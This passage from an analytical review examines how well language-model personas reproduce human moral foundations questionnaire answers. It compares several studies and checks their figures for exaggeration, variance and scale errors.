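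The near-unanimity about politics was an example of what Park and colleagues call the "correct answer" effect, in which at least 99 percent of runs give the same answer to a question on which people disagree. Because of this effect, they could not analyse six of the 14 studies as planned. Of the nine answers they retested with the options reversed, six persisted and three, including the one about politics, did not.

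Park and colleagues also checked whether personas would bring back some variety in GPT-3.5's answers. In one study, people judge whether it is permissible to push a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. In a large human replication, 17 percent said yes. Park and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 random combinations of age, race, religion, gender and education, and it answered no in all 982 runs. A persona that includes a religion may therefore have no effect on answers to some moral questions, at least in this model from 2022.

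GPT-3.5's moral ratings varied between runs, and its purity ratings varied nearly as much as those of human conservatives. This variation was only noise, because every run used the same prompt.

### Distance and variety in open-weight models

Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, moved the test to models that anyone can download and run, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. One prompt began "You are a politically and ethically Conservative", two others replaced "Conservative" with "Liberal" or "Moderate", and a fourth had no persona. Each of the 12 models completed the MFQ 50 times with each prompt, for a total of 2,400 questionnaires. The human data were the same three samples that Abdulhai and colleagues used.

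Münker reports that the models gave inconsistent answers with high variance. The variance figures cover only seven of the 12 models. Across these seven, the variance between runs averaged 0.15 without a persona, 0.18 for the liberal persona, 0.24 for the conservative and 0.37 for the moderate. This is a fair amount of noise for a single respondent who should answer the same way every time, but very low variance for a sample that should stand in for a whole group.

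A Norwegian survey gives a human figure to set beside these. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, list the standard deviation and Cronbach's alpha of each foundation for 1,282 Norwegians. From these one can work out how much people differ on a single item. The sum of the six purity items has a standard deviation of 5.0, and so a variance of 25, and alpha is .72. The variances of the six items then add up to:

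> 25 × (1 − 0.72 × 5/6) = 10

That is a variance of about 1.7 per item, and the average across all five foundations is about 1.4. Münker's conservative personas, at 0.24, had around a sixth of this variance. The Norwegian sample includes people of all political views, but politics explains only a small part of the variation in moral scores, so conservatives alone would probably differ nearly as much. Even the highest variance in Münker's study, from Qwen 72B answering as a moderate, was only 1.12. Münker concedes that low variance may not be desirable in a simulation and that researchers need a human benchmark.

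Conservative personas also matched human conservatives less closely than liberal personas matched human liberals, with average distances of 0.972 and 0.665. Münker interprets this as a left-leaning bias, perhaps from the training data or from the later training that makes models behave acceptably. He calls these numbers mean squared errors in the text but absolute differences in the full table of results, which includes all 12 models. The averages also include the Korean students. Without them, the fit is still worse for conservatives, at 0.90 compared with 0.62 for liberals.

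A distance has no direction, so 0.972 doesn't show whether the simulated conservatives were too moderate or too extreme. Münker's table suggests that many were too extreme. For at least eight of the 12 models, American conservatives were closer to the moderate persona than to the conservative one. With Llama 3 70B, for example, the distance was 0.86 for the moderate persona and 1.50 for the conservative one. If the conservative personas had been too moderate, we would expect the moderate personas to be even further away. The label did work to some extent, since every model's conservative persona was closer to human conservatives than to human liberals.

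For eight models in the table, the distance from the conservative persona drops by exactly 0.37 between American liberals and moderates, and by exactly 0.35 between moderates and conservatives. The simplest explanation is that these personas scored higher than all three human groups on all five foundations. The distance would then be the persona's average score minus the group's average, and conservatives would come out closest because their average across the five is the highest. If so, the simulated conservatives overrated care and fairness as well as purity and authority, whereas GPT-3's conservative persona gave fairness too little weight.

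The wording of the prompt may have contributed. Münker's example prompt lists six answers, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", but then instructs the model to reply with 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. A model that followed this instruction literally could not choose "strongly disagree".

### Predictions about Republicans

Jeoung and colleagues measured direction as well as size, using the exaggeration formula from research on human stereotypes. Their human data came from 919 people who had answered the MFQ and stated their party, but they compared only the 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-72B, with 20 runs per question.

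They asked the model how relevant a consideration is to Republicans when they judge right and wrong, or how far Republicans would agree with a statement. The model had to predict a group's answer rather than take the role of a Republican, so these are not persona prompts, although other work often cites the results as if they were. The wording is also a little ambiguous, since "the Republicans" could mean the party's voters or its politicians. A model could stereotype the party when asked about it this way and still give more realistic answers in the first person, or the reverse.

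The exaggeration measure γ (zero for an accurate average, positive for an exaggerated one) averaged 0.90 for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.60 for GPT-4, 0.45 for Gemini Pro, 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.02 for Llama 2. For Llama 3 8B it was −0.33, which means that this small model understated the differences on balance. Jeoung and colleagues give the figures for separate foundations for four of the models:

| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
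|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.44 | −0.49 | 2.14 | 1.25 | 0.48 |
| Gemini Pro | −0.04 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.49 | −0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.22 | 0.09 | −0.16 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.55 | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.13 | −0.27 |

Llama 2's average was nearly zero because it overstated Republican loyalty and understated the party difference on care, and the errors cancelled out. All four models exaggerated loyalty. Jeoung and colleagues also describe clear exaggeration on authority, but in this breakdown only GPT-4 and Gemini Pro show much of it. On purity, three of the four models placed Republicans slightly too close to Democrats.

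These values describe only the Republican side, which makes some of the models look more accurate than they were. The published γ values and model averages imply that real Republicans scored about 4.3 on authority (on a scale from 1 to 6) and real Democrats about 3.6. Llama 2 was nearly right about Republicans, at 4.2, but put Democrats too low, at 3.1. It therefore predicted a gap of about 1.1 points between the parties, when the real gap was a little over 0.6. GPT-3.5 made the same kind of error. All four models predicted a gap on authority between 1.7 and 3.1 times the real one, even though two of them had a γ close to zero.

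The same seems to have happened with Gemini Pro on purity. It placed Republicans about 0.4 points too low and Democrats more than a full point too low, so the gap between them was too wide even though γ was negative. Llama 2 got the size of the purity gap about right. The study's results are still better for purity than for authority and loyalty, partly because the real parties differ more on purity, which leaves less room to exaggerate.

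Jeoung and colleagues conclude that models exaggerate more than people do, based on a separate set of ten policy questions from the American National Election Studies. On those questions, human guesses about the parties had an average γ of 0.44, and the six models ranged from 0.59 to 1.66. They had no human guesses for the MFQ. The nearest substitute is the 2012 experiment in which Americans answered as a typical conservative, where γ for authority was about 0.6 across both halves of the questionnaire. GPT-4's figure is twice that, and the other three models in the table have lower figures. The comparison is rough because the 2012 participants were website volunteers who played a role instead of making a prediction, and the experiment compared conservatives with liberals, not Republicans with Democrats.

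People in the 2012 experiment underestimated conservatives' concern for care, but GPT-4 and Llama 2 made Republicans too similar to Democrats in this respect.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) has a cleaner comparison, though on environmental attitudes instead of moral foundations. The study asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans for their own views on six statements about green consumption and for their guesses about the other party's views. It also gave the statements to chatbots playing a member of each party. Democrats underestimated Republicans' concern for the environment by 1.49 standard deviations. The Republican chatbot's answers also understated that concern, but only by 0.61 standard deviations.

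### Prompts meant to reduce stereotyping

People who learn that they are relying on a stereotype can sometimes correct for it, so Jeoung and colleagues tested whether a prompt could have the same effect on a model. They tried three additions:

- The awareness prompt explains, before the question, that people tend to overestimate how common a group's distinctive traits are.
- The reasoning prompt asks the model to give reasons for its answer.
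- The feedback prompt shows the model its own first answer along with the explanation from the awareness prompt, and asks for a revised answer.

They also judged the results with a second measure, κ (kappa), which is based on the answer that the model gives disproportionately often for Republicans compared with Democrats. κ is the ratio of those two frequencies divided by the share of real Republicans who give that answer. For example, if a model answers "extremely relevant" in 60 percent of its runs for Republicans and 5 percent of its runs for Democrats, the ratio is 12. If 25 percent of real Republicans give this answer, κ is 12 ÷ 0.25, or 48. A high κ means that the model gives an answer much more often for Republicans than for Democrats, although few real Republicans give it.

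On the MFQ, GPT-4's κ was 157 with the unmodified prompt. It fell to 48 with the awareness prompt, 49 with the reasoning prompt and 18 with the feedback prompt. Feedback also lowered κ from 192 to 40 for Llama 2 and from 59 to 31 for Gemini Pro. For GPT-3.5, the awareness prompt worked best, lowering κ from 72 to 29. The two newer open models improved less reliably. Qwen2.5-72B's κ fell from 19.5 to 10 with feedback but rose slightly with the other two prompts, while Llama 3 8B improved only with the awareness prompt.

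These are large reductions, but κ is a strange measure. Real people's answers have a κ of about 23, so a value well below that is not obviously better than 23. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest γ of all six models but started with a lower κ than real people, because κ depends heavily on how uniform a model's answers are. The ratio of frequencies is as high as it can be if a model always answers 5 for Republicans and 4 for Democrats, and just as high if it always answers 6 and 1, which exaggerates the difference far more.

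A prompt can therefore lower κ just by making the answers more varied. That may be an improvement in itself, since some of these models give such uniform answers, but it does not show that the simulated averages moved closer to the real ones. Showing that would require γ, or the plain gap in scale points, before and after each remedy.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the apparent conflict between these results goes away once one separates the size of an error from its direction. GPT-3's conservative persona was most like human conservatives, Münker's conservative personas matched them poorly, and the Republicans in the predictions of Jeoung and colleagues were too extreme on some foundations. Abdulhai and colleagues and Münker both measured distance, and in both cases personas that overshoot real conservatives would produce the pattern they found. These studies offer little evidence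 that conservative personas generally score lower on authority than real conservatives. GPT-3.5's self-chosen labels had almost no effect, but the model had picked the last option on a list and had not been asked to play a role.

A model's answers under a political label depend partly on its default answers. GPT-3's defaults were close to conservatives' answers, so a conservative label moved it past them, while a liberal label didn't move it far enough to match liberals. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 newer models, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, without giving them a persona. On average they judged violations of loyalty, authority and purity less severely than a representative American sample had, and violations of care and fairness more severely.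 The larger and more capable models from each company were generally further from the human averages. A conservative label would have to change such a model's answers more to match conservatives, so results from GPT-3 are a poor guide to its effect. However, Kirgis used different questions from the MFQ, which may partly explain the change since GPT-3.

Newer models also differ from one another in their default answers. In 2026, Andersen and Dichas gave the Norwegian MFQ to six open models. Without a persona, Gemma 4 scored close to the Norwegian average on loyalty, authority and purity, but about a point per item above it on care and fairness. Qwen3-14B scored more than a point per item above the Norwegian average on purity.

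The strength of the prompt also matters. Andersen and Dichas wrote one persona that described the values of care and fairness and another that described loyalty, authority and purity. Switching between them moved Gemma 4's foundation scores, which run from 6 to 36, by about 16 points on average. The standard deviation among Norwegians is only 4 to 5 points. A large shift was predictable because such personas practically dictate the answers, but it shows that nothing in the model kept the scores within a range common among people. By contrast, a plain description of a Norwegian survey respondent brought the three models that gave usable answers closer to the national average.

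Some of the differences between studies may come from how the answer scale is numbered rather than from politics. When Andersen and Dichas reversed the numbering, the distance between Gemma 4's default profile and the Norwegian average fell by about half, and the same happened with Qwen3-14B. Jeoung and colleagues reversed the scale for care and fairness but not for the other three foundations, so part of the contrast they found between foundations could come from the numbering.

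Three of the six models in the Norwegian study also failed its two attention checks, one of which is an item about being good at maths. Some of these models gave middling answers to everything, so their average scores looked convincingly human. Abdulhai et al. and Münker both reproduce the check items but do not report excluding any model for failing them. A few of the better matches in the older studies could therefore come from models whose answers had little to do with the questions.

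## Moral questionnaires answered from a biography or demographic profile

*Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) compared label personas directly with biographies. On purity and authority, the models' answers were much further from those of real conservatives with the biographies than with the label, though the published numbers need some checking. A biography describes a person, such as a 57-year-old school bus driver in rural Georgia, who has a church and money worries as well as a political outlook. It is an obvious remedy for the limits of a label persona because different lives ought to produce different answers.

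### Fourteen lives on each side

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues gave statements from moral foundations research to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model with few safety restrictions. Newer models had surpassed all four by the time the paper appeared in October 2025. Each model answered without a persona, with a political label and with a biography. The label prompt asked for the perspective of someone with a liberal or conservative ideology, "while not centering or emphasizing this theme". That instruction probably weakened the label's effect, so the comparison with the biographies is somewhat unfair.

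To write the biographies, they used Pew Research Center surveys to list the traits most strongly associated with conservatives and liberals. The conservative list includes being white, male, Protestant, rural, aged 45 to 65 and without a college degree, valuing family time, and having worsening finances. The liberal list is close to the reverse. They then invented 14 conservatives and 14 liberals, giving each four to nine of the traits.

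John Davidson, one of the conservatives, is 61 and owns a hardware store in a small Iowa town, where he struggles to compete with big chains and online shops. He went to work straight after high school and learned the business on the job. According to his biography, his "Protestant values emphasize hard work and family responsibility". The biography doesn't mention politics, chastity or obedience. It is unclear whether the prompt also told the model that John was a conservative. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe the persona in their research question as an addition to a political identity, but elsewhere they present the biographies as a less explicit cue.

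The human answers came from American volunteers, only 500 of them conservative. Graham and colleagues later analysed the same volunteers' guesses about typical liberals and conservatives. The table shows how far the models' average answers exceeded those of the real conservatives. The effect size d is this gap divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call a d of 0.8 or more large.

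| Condition | Purity gap | Purity d | Authority gap | Authority d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Conservative label | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Conservative biography | 1.38 | 2.30 | 1.38 | 2.64 |

The two effect sizes for the biographies are the largest in the study. The conservative label had made almost no difference, since the models' answers under it differed significantly from their default answers only on fairness. The biographies also increased the models' overestimate of loyalty, from 0.80 points with the label to 1.13, but they reduced the overestimate of care from 0.80 to 0.56 and that of fairness from 0.63 to 0.29.

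### Checking the numbers

The published table gives the purity gap for the conservative label as −0.490, but the minus sign is a mistake. The default answers were 0.654 above those of real conservatives, and the table also puts the label answers 0.164 below the default ones, which leaves them 0.490 above real conservatives. The biography answers were a further 0.889 higher, which gives the published gap of 1.379. By the same arithmetic, four of the five gaps for the liberal biographies should be negative but appear as positive. The simulated liberals scored below real liberals on everything except care, by as much as 0.54 points on authority.

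A more serious problem concerns the answer scale. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe it as running from 1 to 6, but the prompt they quote, in the published version too, asks for a number from 0 to 5. The human averages are on a scale from 0 to 5. If the researchers added a point to the models' answers and not to the human ones, all the gaps are one point too high:

| Condition | Purity, as published | Purity, minus one point | Authority, as published | Authority, minus one point |
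|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.65 | −0.35 | 0.48 | −0.52 |
| Conservative label | 0.49 | −0.51 | 0.44 | −0.56 |
| Conservative biography | 1.38 | 0.38 | 1.38 | 0.38 |

In that case the main finding would be reversed. On both foundations, answers based on the biographies would be closer to those of real conservatives than answers based on the label, which would make conservatives seem too mild.

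The researchers could not have made the opposite error of adding a point only to the human answers. The real conservatives averaged about 3.03 on purity across both halves of the questionnaire. If the researchers had recorded this as 4.03, the models' biography answers would have averaged 5.41, which is above the scale's maximum of 5.

The models' scores could be one point too high, but this is unlikely. Their default care score, calculated from the published results, is about 3.9, so the corrected score would be 2.9, lower than that of the real conservatives. But Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, found default care scores of 5.00 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.57 for DeepSeek V3. If those two models scored similarly in the earlier test, the other two would have to average about 1.1, which is close to not caring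 about harm at all. The models most likely answered from 0 to 5, as the prompt told them to, and the description of the scale is probably wrong.

An extra point would raise the scores of simulated liberals and conservatives equally, so it would not affect the gap between them. The next table gives that gap (conservatives minus liberals) for real people, for the two kinds of persona, and for the 2012 volunteers who answered as a typical liberal or conservative. The figures for real people and for the personas follow from the published differences, with the signs corrected.

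| Foundation | Real people | Label | Biography | People's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.55 | 0.03 | −0.28 | −1.16 |
| Fairness | −0.67 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −1.41 |
| Loyalty | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| Authority | 0.82 | 1.55 | 2.74 | 1.54 |
| Purity | 1.04 | 1.50 | 2.57 | 1.72 |

On loyalty, authority and purity, the label produced gaps about as wide as people imagine. The biographies produced much wider gaps, 2.5 times the real one on purity and 3.4 times on authority. On care and fairness, where people also exaggerate the difference between the two sides, the models understated it.

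The models and the real people may also have been compared on different questions. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe giving the models only agreement statements, but the figures for real people match the volunteers' averages over both the relevance and agreement halves of the questionnaire. On the agreement statements alone, the real gap is 1.41 for purity and 1.19 for authority, and people's guesses are 2.12 and 2.03. Compared with these figures, the gap produced by the label would be nearly right for purity and only moderately wrong for authority, while the gaps produced by the biographies would still exceed even people's guesses.

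The effect sizes also show how much the answers varied, because dividing a gap by its d gives the standard deviation used in the calculation. For purity, this is about 1.01 with the label and 0.60 with the biographies. The human conservatives are the same in both cases, so the drop must come from the simulated ones. Four models answering from 14 different biographies gave more uniform answers about purity than real conservatives do. With the label's standard deviation, d for the biographies would have been about 1.4 instead of 2.30, so the reported effect sizes reflect both exaggeration and reduced variety. For care, fairness and loyalty, the implied standard deviation rose from about 1.0 to about 1.2. The biographies added variety on those three foundations but reduced it on the two where the simulated conservatives were already most extreme.

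### What the biographies have in common

None of this shows which part of a biography the models reacted to, because the conservatives and liberals also differ in religion and age. Of the 14 conservatives, 12 have some tie to a Protestant or Catholic church and 13 are 46 or older. All 14 live in small towns or the countryside, and they do manual or service work or run small businesses. The 14 liberals are all atheists, agnostics or otherwise uninvolved in religion, and 12 of them are 35 or younger.

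Religion is the most obvious explanation for the rise in purity scores, because churchgoers score higher on purity whatever their politics. Jeoung and colleagues found little exaggeration of purity when they asked models about Republicans by party name, which is consistent with the churches in the biographies having made the difference. But authority scores rose just as much, and age, class or living in the countryside could as easily explain that. To find out, researchers would have to change one trait at a time, for instance by making John Davidson an atheist and keeping the rest of his biography the same. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues suggest such an experiment as future work.

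The researchers' choice of traits is itself a problem. Each trait is more common among conservatives than among liberals, but few conservatives have eight of them at once. Someone who combines them all fits the stereotype of a conservative much more closely than the average conservative does. Bordalo and colleagues explain human stereotypes by people's tendency to think first of a group's most distinctive members. Here, the researchers had already selected such members before the model answered anything. The set includes no suburban accountant, secular conservative or libertarian.

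A real 61-year-old Protestant shopkeeper in Iowa might well score higher on purity than the conservatives in the comparison group. Those conservatives answered the questionnaire on a psychology website in 2009 or earlier, as part of a sample with a median age of 28, and Graham and colleagues note that too many of them were only slightly conservative. The right comparison would be with real people who fit the biographies, but the study doesn't include any.

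But the mildness of the volunteers can explain only part of the gap. Those who placed themselves at the conservative end of the scale averaged about 3.2 on purity and 3.5 on authority, while the biography personas averaged about 4.4 and 4.6. For the models to be right, real people like John Davidson would have to score more than a point higher than the most conservative volunteers on both foundations. That seems unlikely, especially for authority, which is less closely linked to churchgoing than purity is.

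### Profiles drawn at random

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, chose each persona's sex, age, income, family situation, education, work, ethnic group, religion and country separately and at random, rather than describing typical people. One persona is a divorced Black Muslim farm owner of 33, born in Macao and living in Italy, who is in the top income bracket and never went to primary school. Such a person may not exist, but the method breaks up the combinations of traits that make John Davidson hard to interpret. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, completed the MFQ as 200 of these personas, and the researchers repeated this with new sets of personas.

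To measure how far personas move a model, Lee and colleagues calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its default answers and its answers in persona (0 for identical distributions, 1 for no overlap). They also measured how much the persona answers bunch together:

| Foundation | Divergence from default answers | Share of answers in the two most common neighbouring options |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.29 | 88.5% |
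| Fairness | 0.29 | 90.6% |
| Loyalty | 0.47 | 68.1% |
| Authority | 0.48 | 66.0% |
| Purity | 0.43 | 61.9% |

On average, a demographic profile changes a model's answers about purity and authority more than its answers about care and fairness. Lee and colleagues call the resistance on care and fairness "inertia" and suggest that it comes partly from training models to avoid harm. Some models depart from this pattern. Personas changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers more on fairness (0.48) than on purity (0.33), and changed GPT-4o's answers equally on care and purity (0.46).

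The divergence doesn't show whether personas made the answers more traditional, less traditional or only more varied. The bunching figures are also hard to interpret, because Lee and colleagues seem to pool all the items in each foundation. If a model always agrees that children should learn respect for authority and always disagrees that soldiers should obey wrong orders, its authority answers will look varied even though no persona changed them. Their item-by-item charts suggest this happened often, since many items got much the same answer from nearly every persona.

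They also found that average scores from separate sets of 200 personas correlated at about 0.99 or higher, and concluded that the bias comes from the model rather than the choice of personas. But two random samples of 200 real people would also have very similar averages, so a high correlation would be expected whether or not the individual personas differ realistically.

The inertia looks less strange when compared with human scores. *The Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) gives average scores for politically moderate Americans. They scored above their overall average by 0.51 points for care and 0.56 for fairness, and below it by 0.19 for loyalty, 0.11 for authority and 0.76 for purity. For GPT-4o with random personas, the corresponding figures in one of the sets were 0.64 and 0.53 above, and 0.42, 0.28 and 0.47 below. Most people put care and fairness first,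 so a model that does so under most personas is not obviously wrong. It would be wrong to do so under every persona, but these averages can't show whether GPT-4o does.

The order of the options or items also affects scores. When Lee and colleagues randomised it in a check with 60 personas, the score for authority rose from 0.54 points below the overall average to 0.08 below. That shift is about as large as many of the differences that researchers attribute to personas.

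A second questionnaire, on general values, gives the most useful result on bundled traits. With three of the models, Lee and colleagues measured the effects of religion, ethnic group and sex separately. Religion had a very large effect on Tradition scores, with a d of up to 1.42 between religious groups. Nonreligious personas averaged 2.48, Protestants 3.76, Catholics 3.89 and Orthodox Christians 4.32. Ethnic group had a moderate effect (0.53) and sex almost none. So one word about religion can change a model's answers a lot, even when the rest of the profile is random. This makes religion a more plausible cause of the high purity scores in the biographies, though Tradition is not the same as purity, and one of its items is directly about following religious customs. Lee and colleagues did not test age or class in this way.

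### Movement between personas and within one

To distinguish a persona's effect from instability in a model's answers, Costa and colleagues had fifteen models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, answer each of the 30 MFQ items ten times as each of 100 personas. They used a low temperature to limit random variation. The personas are short descriptions from a large existing collection, and most mention neither religion nor politics. They include a hardcore fan of a Utah soccer team, a mission analyst who maps space trajectories, and a former military nurse with a passion for artisanal cheese.

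From these answers they calculated two numbers for each model:

- Susceptibility measures how much the personas differ. For each item, one takes the average answer of every persona and calculates the standard deviation of those averages. Susceptibility is the mean of these standard deviations over all 30 items.
- Robustness measures how consistent each persona is. One calculates the standard deviation of the ten repeated answers, averages it over all personas and items, and divides 1 by the result.

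Robustness varied widely between models. It was about 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose repeated answers differed by about 0.01 points, and about 3.3 for Grok 4, whose repeated answers differed by about 0.3 points. Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even in the least consistent models, the differences between personas were more than twice as large as the noise in a single persona's repeated answers. This noise grows quickly at higher temperatures, while the differences between personas change only moderately.

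Averaged over the 15 models, susceptibility was highest for the purity foundation (0.98), followed by loyalty (0.89) and authority (0.86), and was lower for care (0.63) and fairness (0.55). Lee and colleagues found the same division, but this study used newer models and a measure that treats each item separately, which avoids the problem of combined items.

Costa and colleagues did not compare these figures with people. The Norwegian survey used in the previous section implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 among people on a single purity item. By that rough standard, personas varied somewhat less than people do in most models and slightly more in Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 1.41. The hundred personas, which include soccer fans and mission analysts, are not a sample of any population, so this shows only that personas can produce a humanlike amount of variety, not that the right personas get the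 right scores.

There are reasons to doubt that the models' answers match those of real people. Costa and colleagues list average scores for three of the personas. The models gave 4.40 for purity and 4.58 for authority to a traditionalist who firmly believes that people should celebrate Christmas only in December. They gave 1.02 and 1.64 to a statistician who is cautious about a technique for simplifying data. Views on when to celebrate Christmas are weak evidence of views on chastity, yet the two personas differ on purity by 3.4 points on a five-point range. That is about five times the real gap between liberals and conservatives on the relevance items and more than twice the gap on the agreement items.

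A model can be robust and still have this problem. If it gave the traditionalist the same extreme answer ten times out of ten, a researcher who checked only for consistency would be reassured.

Costa and colleagues suggest that susceptibility comes from the text models learn from and robustness from their later training, because models from the same company had similar robustness but not clearly similar susceptibility. If so, companies' efforts to make models behave well may have left the underlying associations largely intact. The evidence that susceptibility comes from the text is thin. Company accounted for 54 percent of the variation in susceptibility, which is not small, but the effect was not statistically significant with only 15 models to compare.

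### Why the default purity scores disagree

The two MFQ studies report very different scores for models without a persona. Costa and colleagues found an average purity score of 1.95 on a scale from 0 to 5, while the figures of Smith-Vaniz and colleagues imply an average of about 3.7, well above that of real conservatives. The table compares both studies' scores with those of politically moderate Americans on the same scale.

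| Respondents | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate Americans | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Fifteen models, average (Costa) | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Four models, average (Smith-Vaniz) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini alone (Costa) | 5.0 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The score of 1.95 is low only by comparison with the other study. It is close to that of a moderate American.

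A one-point error in the scale would bring the purity scores closer together, but it can't be the main explanation because the two studies nearly agree on care and fairness. Subtracting a point from the four models' scores would remove that agreement.

The choice of models accounts for some of the difference. The average of 1.95 comes from scores ranging from 0.83 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 3.52 for GPT-4.1 Nano. GPT-4o Mini, which was in both studies, scored 3.32, while the larger GPT-4o scored 1.83, so Smith-Vaniz and colleagues happened to choose a model with an unusually high score. But DeepSeek V3 scored only 2.55, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the successor to the Claude model they used, scored 2.00. If the DeepSeek and Claude versions in their study had given similar answers, Vicuna would have needed to score almost 7, on a scale with a maximum of 5, to bring the average up to 3.7.

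Something in the procedure must therefore have raised the scores too, and the best candidate is a tendency to agree with statements. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found that their models agreed more than people did with statements of every kind, and suspected either this tendency or an effect of their prompt. A tendency to agree will raise purity and authority scores most, because care and fairness scores are already near the top, and the table shows this pattern. The prompts also differed in ways that could matter. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues required a bare number and allowed for several questions at once, while Costa and colleagues asked one question at a time and let the model explain its rating afterwards. Costa and colleagues also had the model rate how relevant some considerations were, and a tendency to agree affects relevance ratings less. The higher temperatures in the earlier study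 are a poor explanation, since random answers would average 2.5, not 3.7.

Running GPT-4o Mini with both prompts would show how much each factor contributes. Until someone does this, it is risky to describe a single default morality of language models. It is also risky to judge a persona by how far it moves a model from its default, because the same conservative biography would appear to raise purity by 0.7 points in one study and by about 2.5 in the other.

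### More detail, or different detail

Taken at face value, the comparison by Smith-Vaniz and colleagues counts against adding detail, because the biographies left simulated respondents further from real people than the label did, especially for conservatives. Summed over all five foundations, the distance between simulated and real conservatives was 3.5 points by default, 3.1 with the label and 4.7 with the biographies. For liberals, it was 0.8 with the label and 1.2 with the biographies.

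The amount of detail probably does not explain the purity and authority scores. One sentence about a traditionalist and Christmas produced scores of 4.40 and 4.58, and conservative biographies with whole paragraphs about work, family and money trouble produced about 4.41 and 4.61. The match is partly a coincidence, since the models and prompts differed. Still, it suggests that the models used the paragraphs mainly to identify a type of person, and that further details, such as the hardware store and the diner, made little difference to the answers.

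On this reading, a biography makes a model's answers less accurate when all its details fit the same stereotype, as they do if a researcher picks the traits most typical of a group. Real lives include details that don't fit, such as a devout churchgoer's liberal politics or a conservative's indifference to religion. Personas built from interviews or real survey records include such details, so they may bring a model's answers closer to those of real people where invented biographies have not.

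## Moral dilemmas and written arguments

A questionnaire score shows how strongly a simulated conservative condemns something, but not why. Suppose a teenager skips his grandmother's funeral mass to go to a party. One person may object because he disobeyed his parents, another because he treated something sacred as trivial, and a third because he hurt his family. All three might choose the same number on a scale. If a model has to write out its reasons, researchers can see which concerns it attributes to conservatives, and whether it discusses the case or only conservative values in general. Written reasons are harder to evaluate, though, because they don't come with a score and researchers rarely have arguments that real conservatives wrote about the same cases.

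### Counting moral words

*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022), an early test of this kind, used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT, a family of open models from Meta. Each prompt described a situation, gave the model a "liberal" or "conservative" identity, and stated whether the act was moral or immoral. The model then wrote a justification of up to about 50 words. Because the prompt fixed the verdict, the liberal and conservative answers could differ only in their reasons. Simmons used 3,000 situations with both identities and both verdicts, for a total of 12,000 prompts per model.

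To score the answers, Simmons used three moral foundations dictionaries, which are lists of words that researchers associate with each foundation. The oldest has 324 word stems and the newest 3,270 words. The score for a foundation is its share of all the moral words in the text:

> authority score = authority words ÷ words for all five foundations

A justification with two care words, one fairness word and one authority word has an authority score of 25 percent. Simmons compared the liberal and conservative scores for the same situation and verdict, then averaged the differences.

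Four models, five foundations and three dictionaries gave 60 average differences. Of these, 49 were in the direction moral foundations theory predicts, and the other 11 were all smaller than one percentage point. In GPT-3 and OPT, the conservative label raised the share of purity words most, while in GPT-3.5 it had the largest effect on authority words.

Dictionary scores are a crude measure of reasons. Simmons merged the words for virtues and vices, so "obey" and "rebel" would both count towards authority. A count can't distinguish an appeal to authority from an attack on it, which is the same problem as with the Unitarian sermons. The five shares also add up to 100 percent, so if a simulated conservative uses fewer care words, the authority share rises even when the text contains no more words about authority.

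Simmons also examined whether larger models followed the theory more closely. The correlation with size was 0.69 across five OPT models and 0.23 across four GPT-3 models. It rose to 0.84 when Simmons added two GPT-3.5 models to the GPT-3 group. But three of those six models have the same estimated size, and the GPT-3.5 models had received extra training, so training may matter as much as size.

The measure behind these correlations adds up the shifts in the predicted direction and does not penalise a model for shifts larger than the real differences between liberals and conservatives. A model whose simulated conservatives wrote about nothing except obedience and purity would score higher than one that matched real conservatives exactly. The larger models' higher scores could therefore mean greater accuracy or greater exaggeration. The count of 49 out of 60 has the same weakness, since it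 records only the direction of each difference. Simmons cites a 2020 replication of the human research that found smaller differences in moral language between liberals and conservatives than the original study had, so a large difference between simulated groups is not evidence of accuracy.

One part of the study did use human writing. Several people had explained their judgments of the same situations, and Simmons treated their average use of each moral foundation as the consensus. One GPT-3.5 model's justifications were generally further from this consensus than individual people's. The comparison slightly favored people because the average included their own texts. More importantly, Simmons did not separate the human writers by politics, so the comparison cannot show whether the simulated conservatives reasoned like real ones.

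### Blame in everyday quarrels

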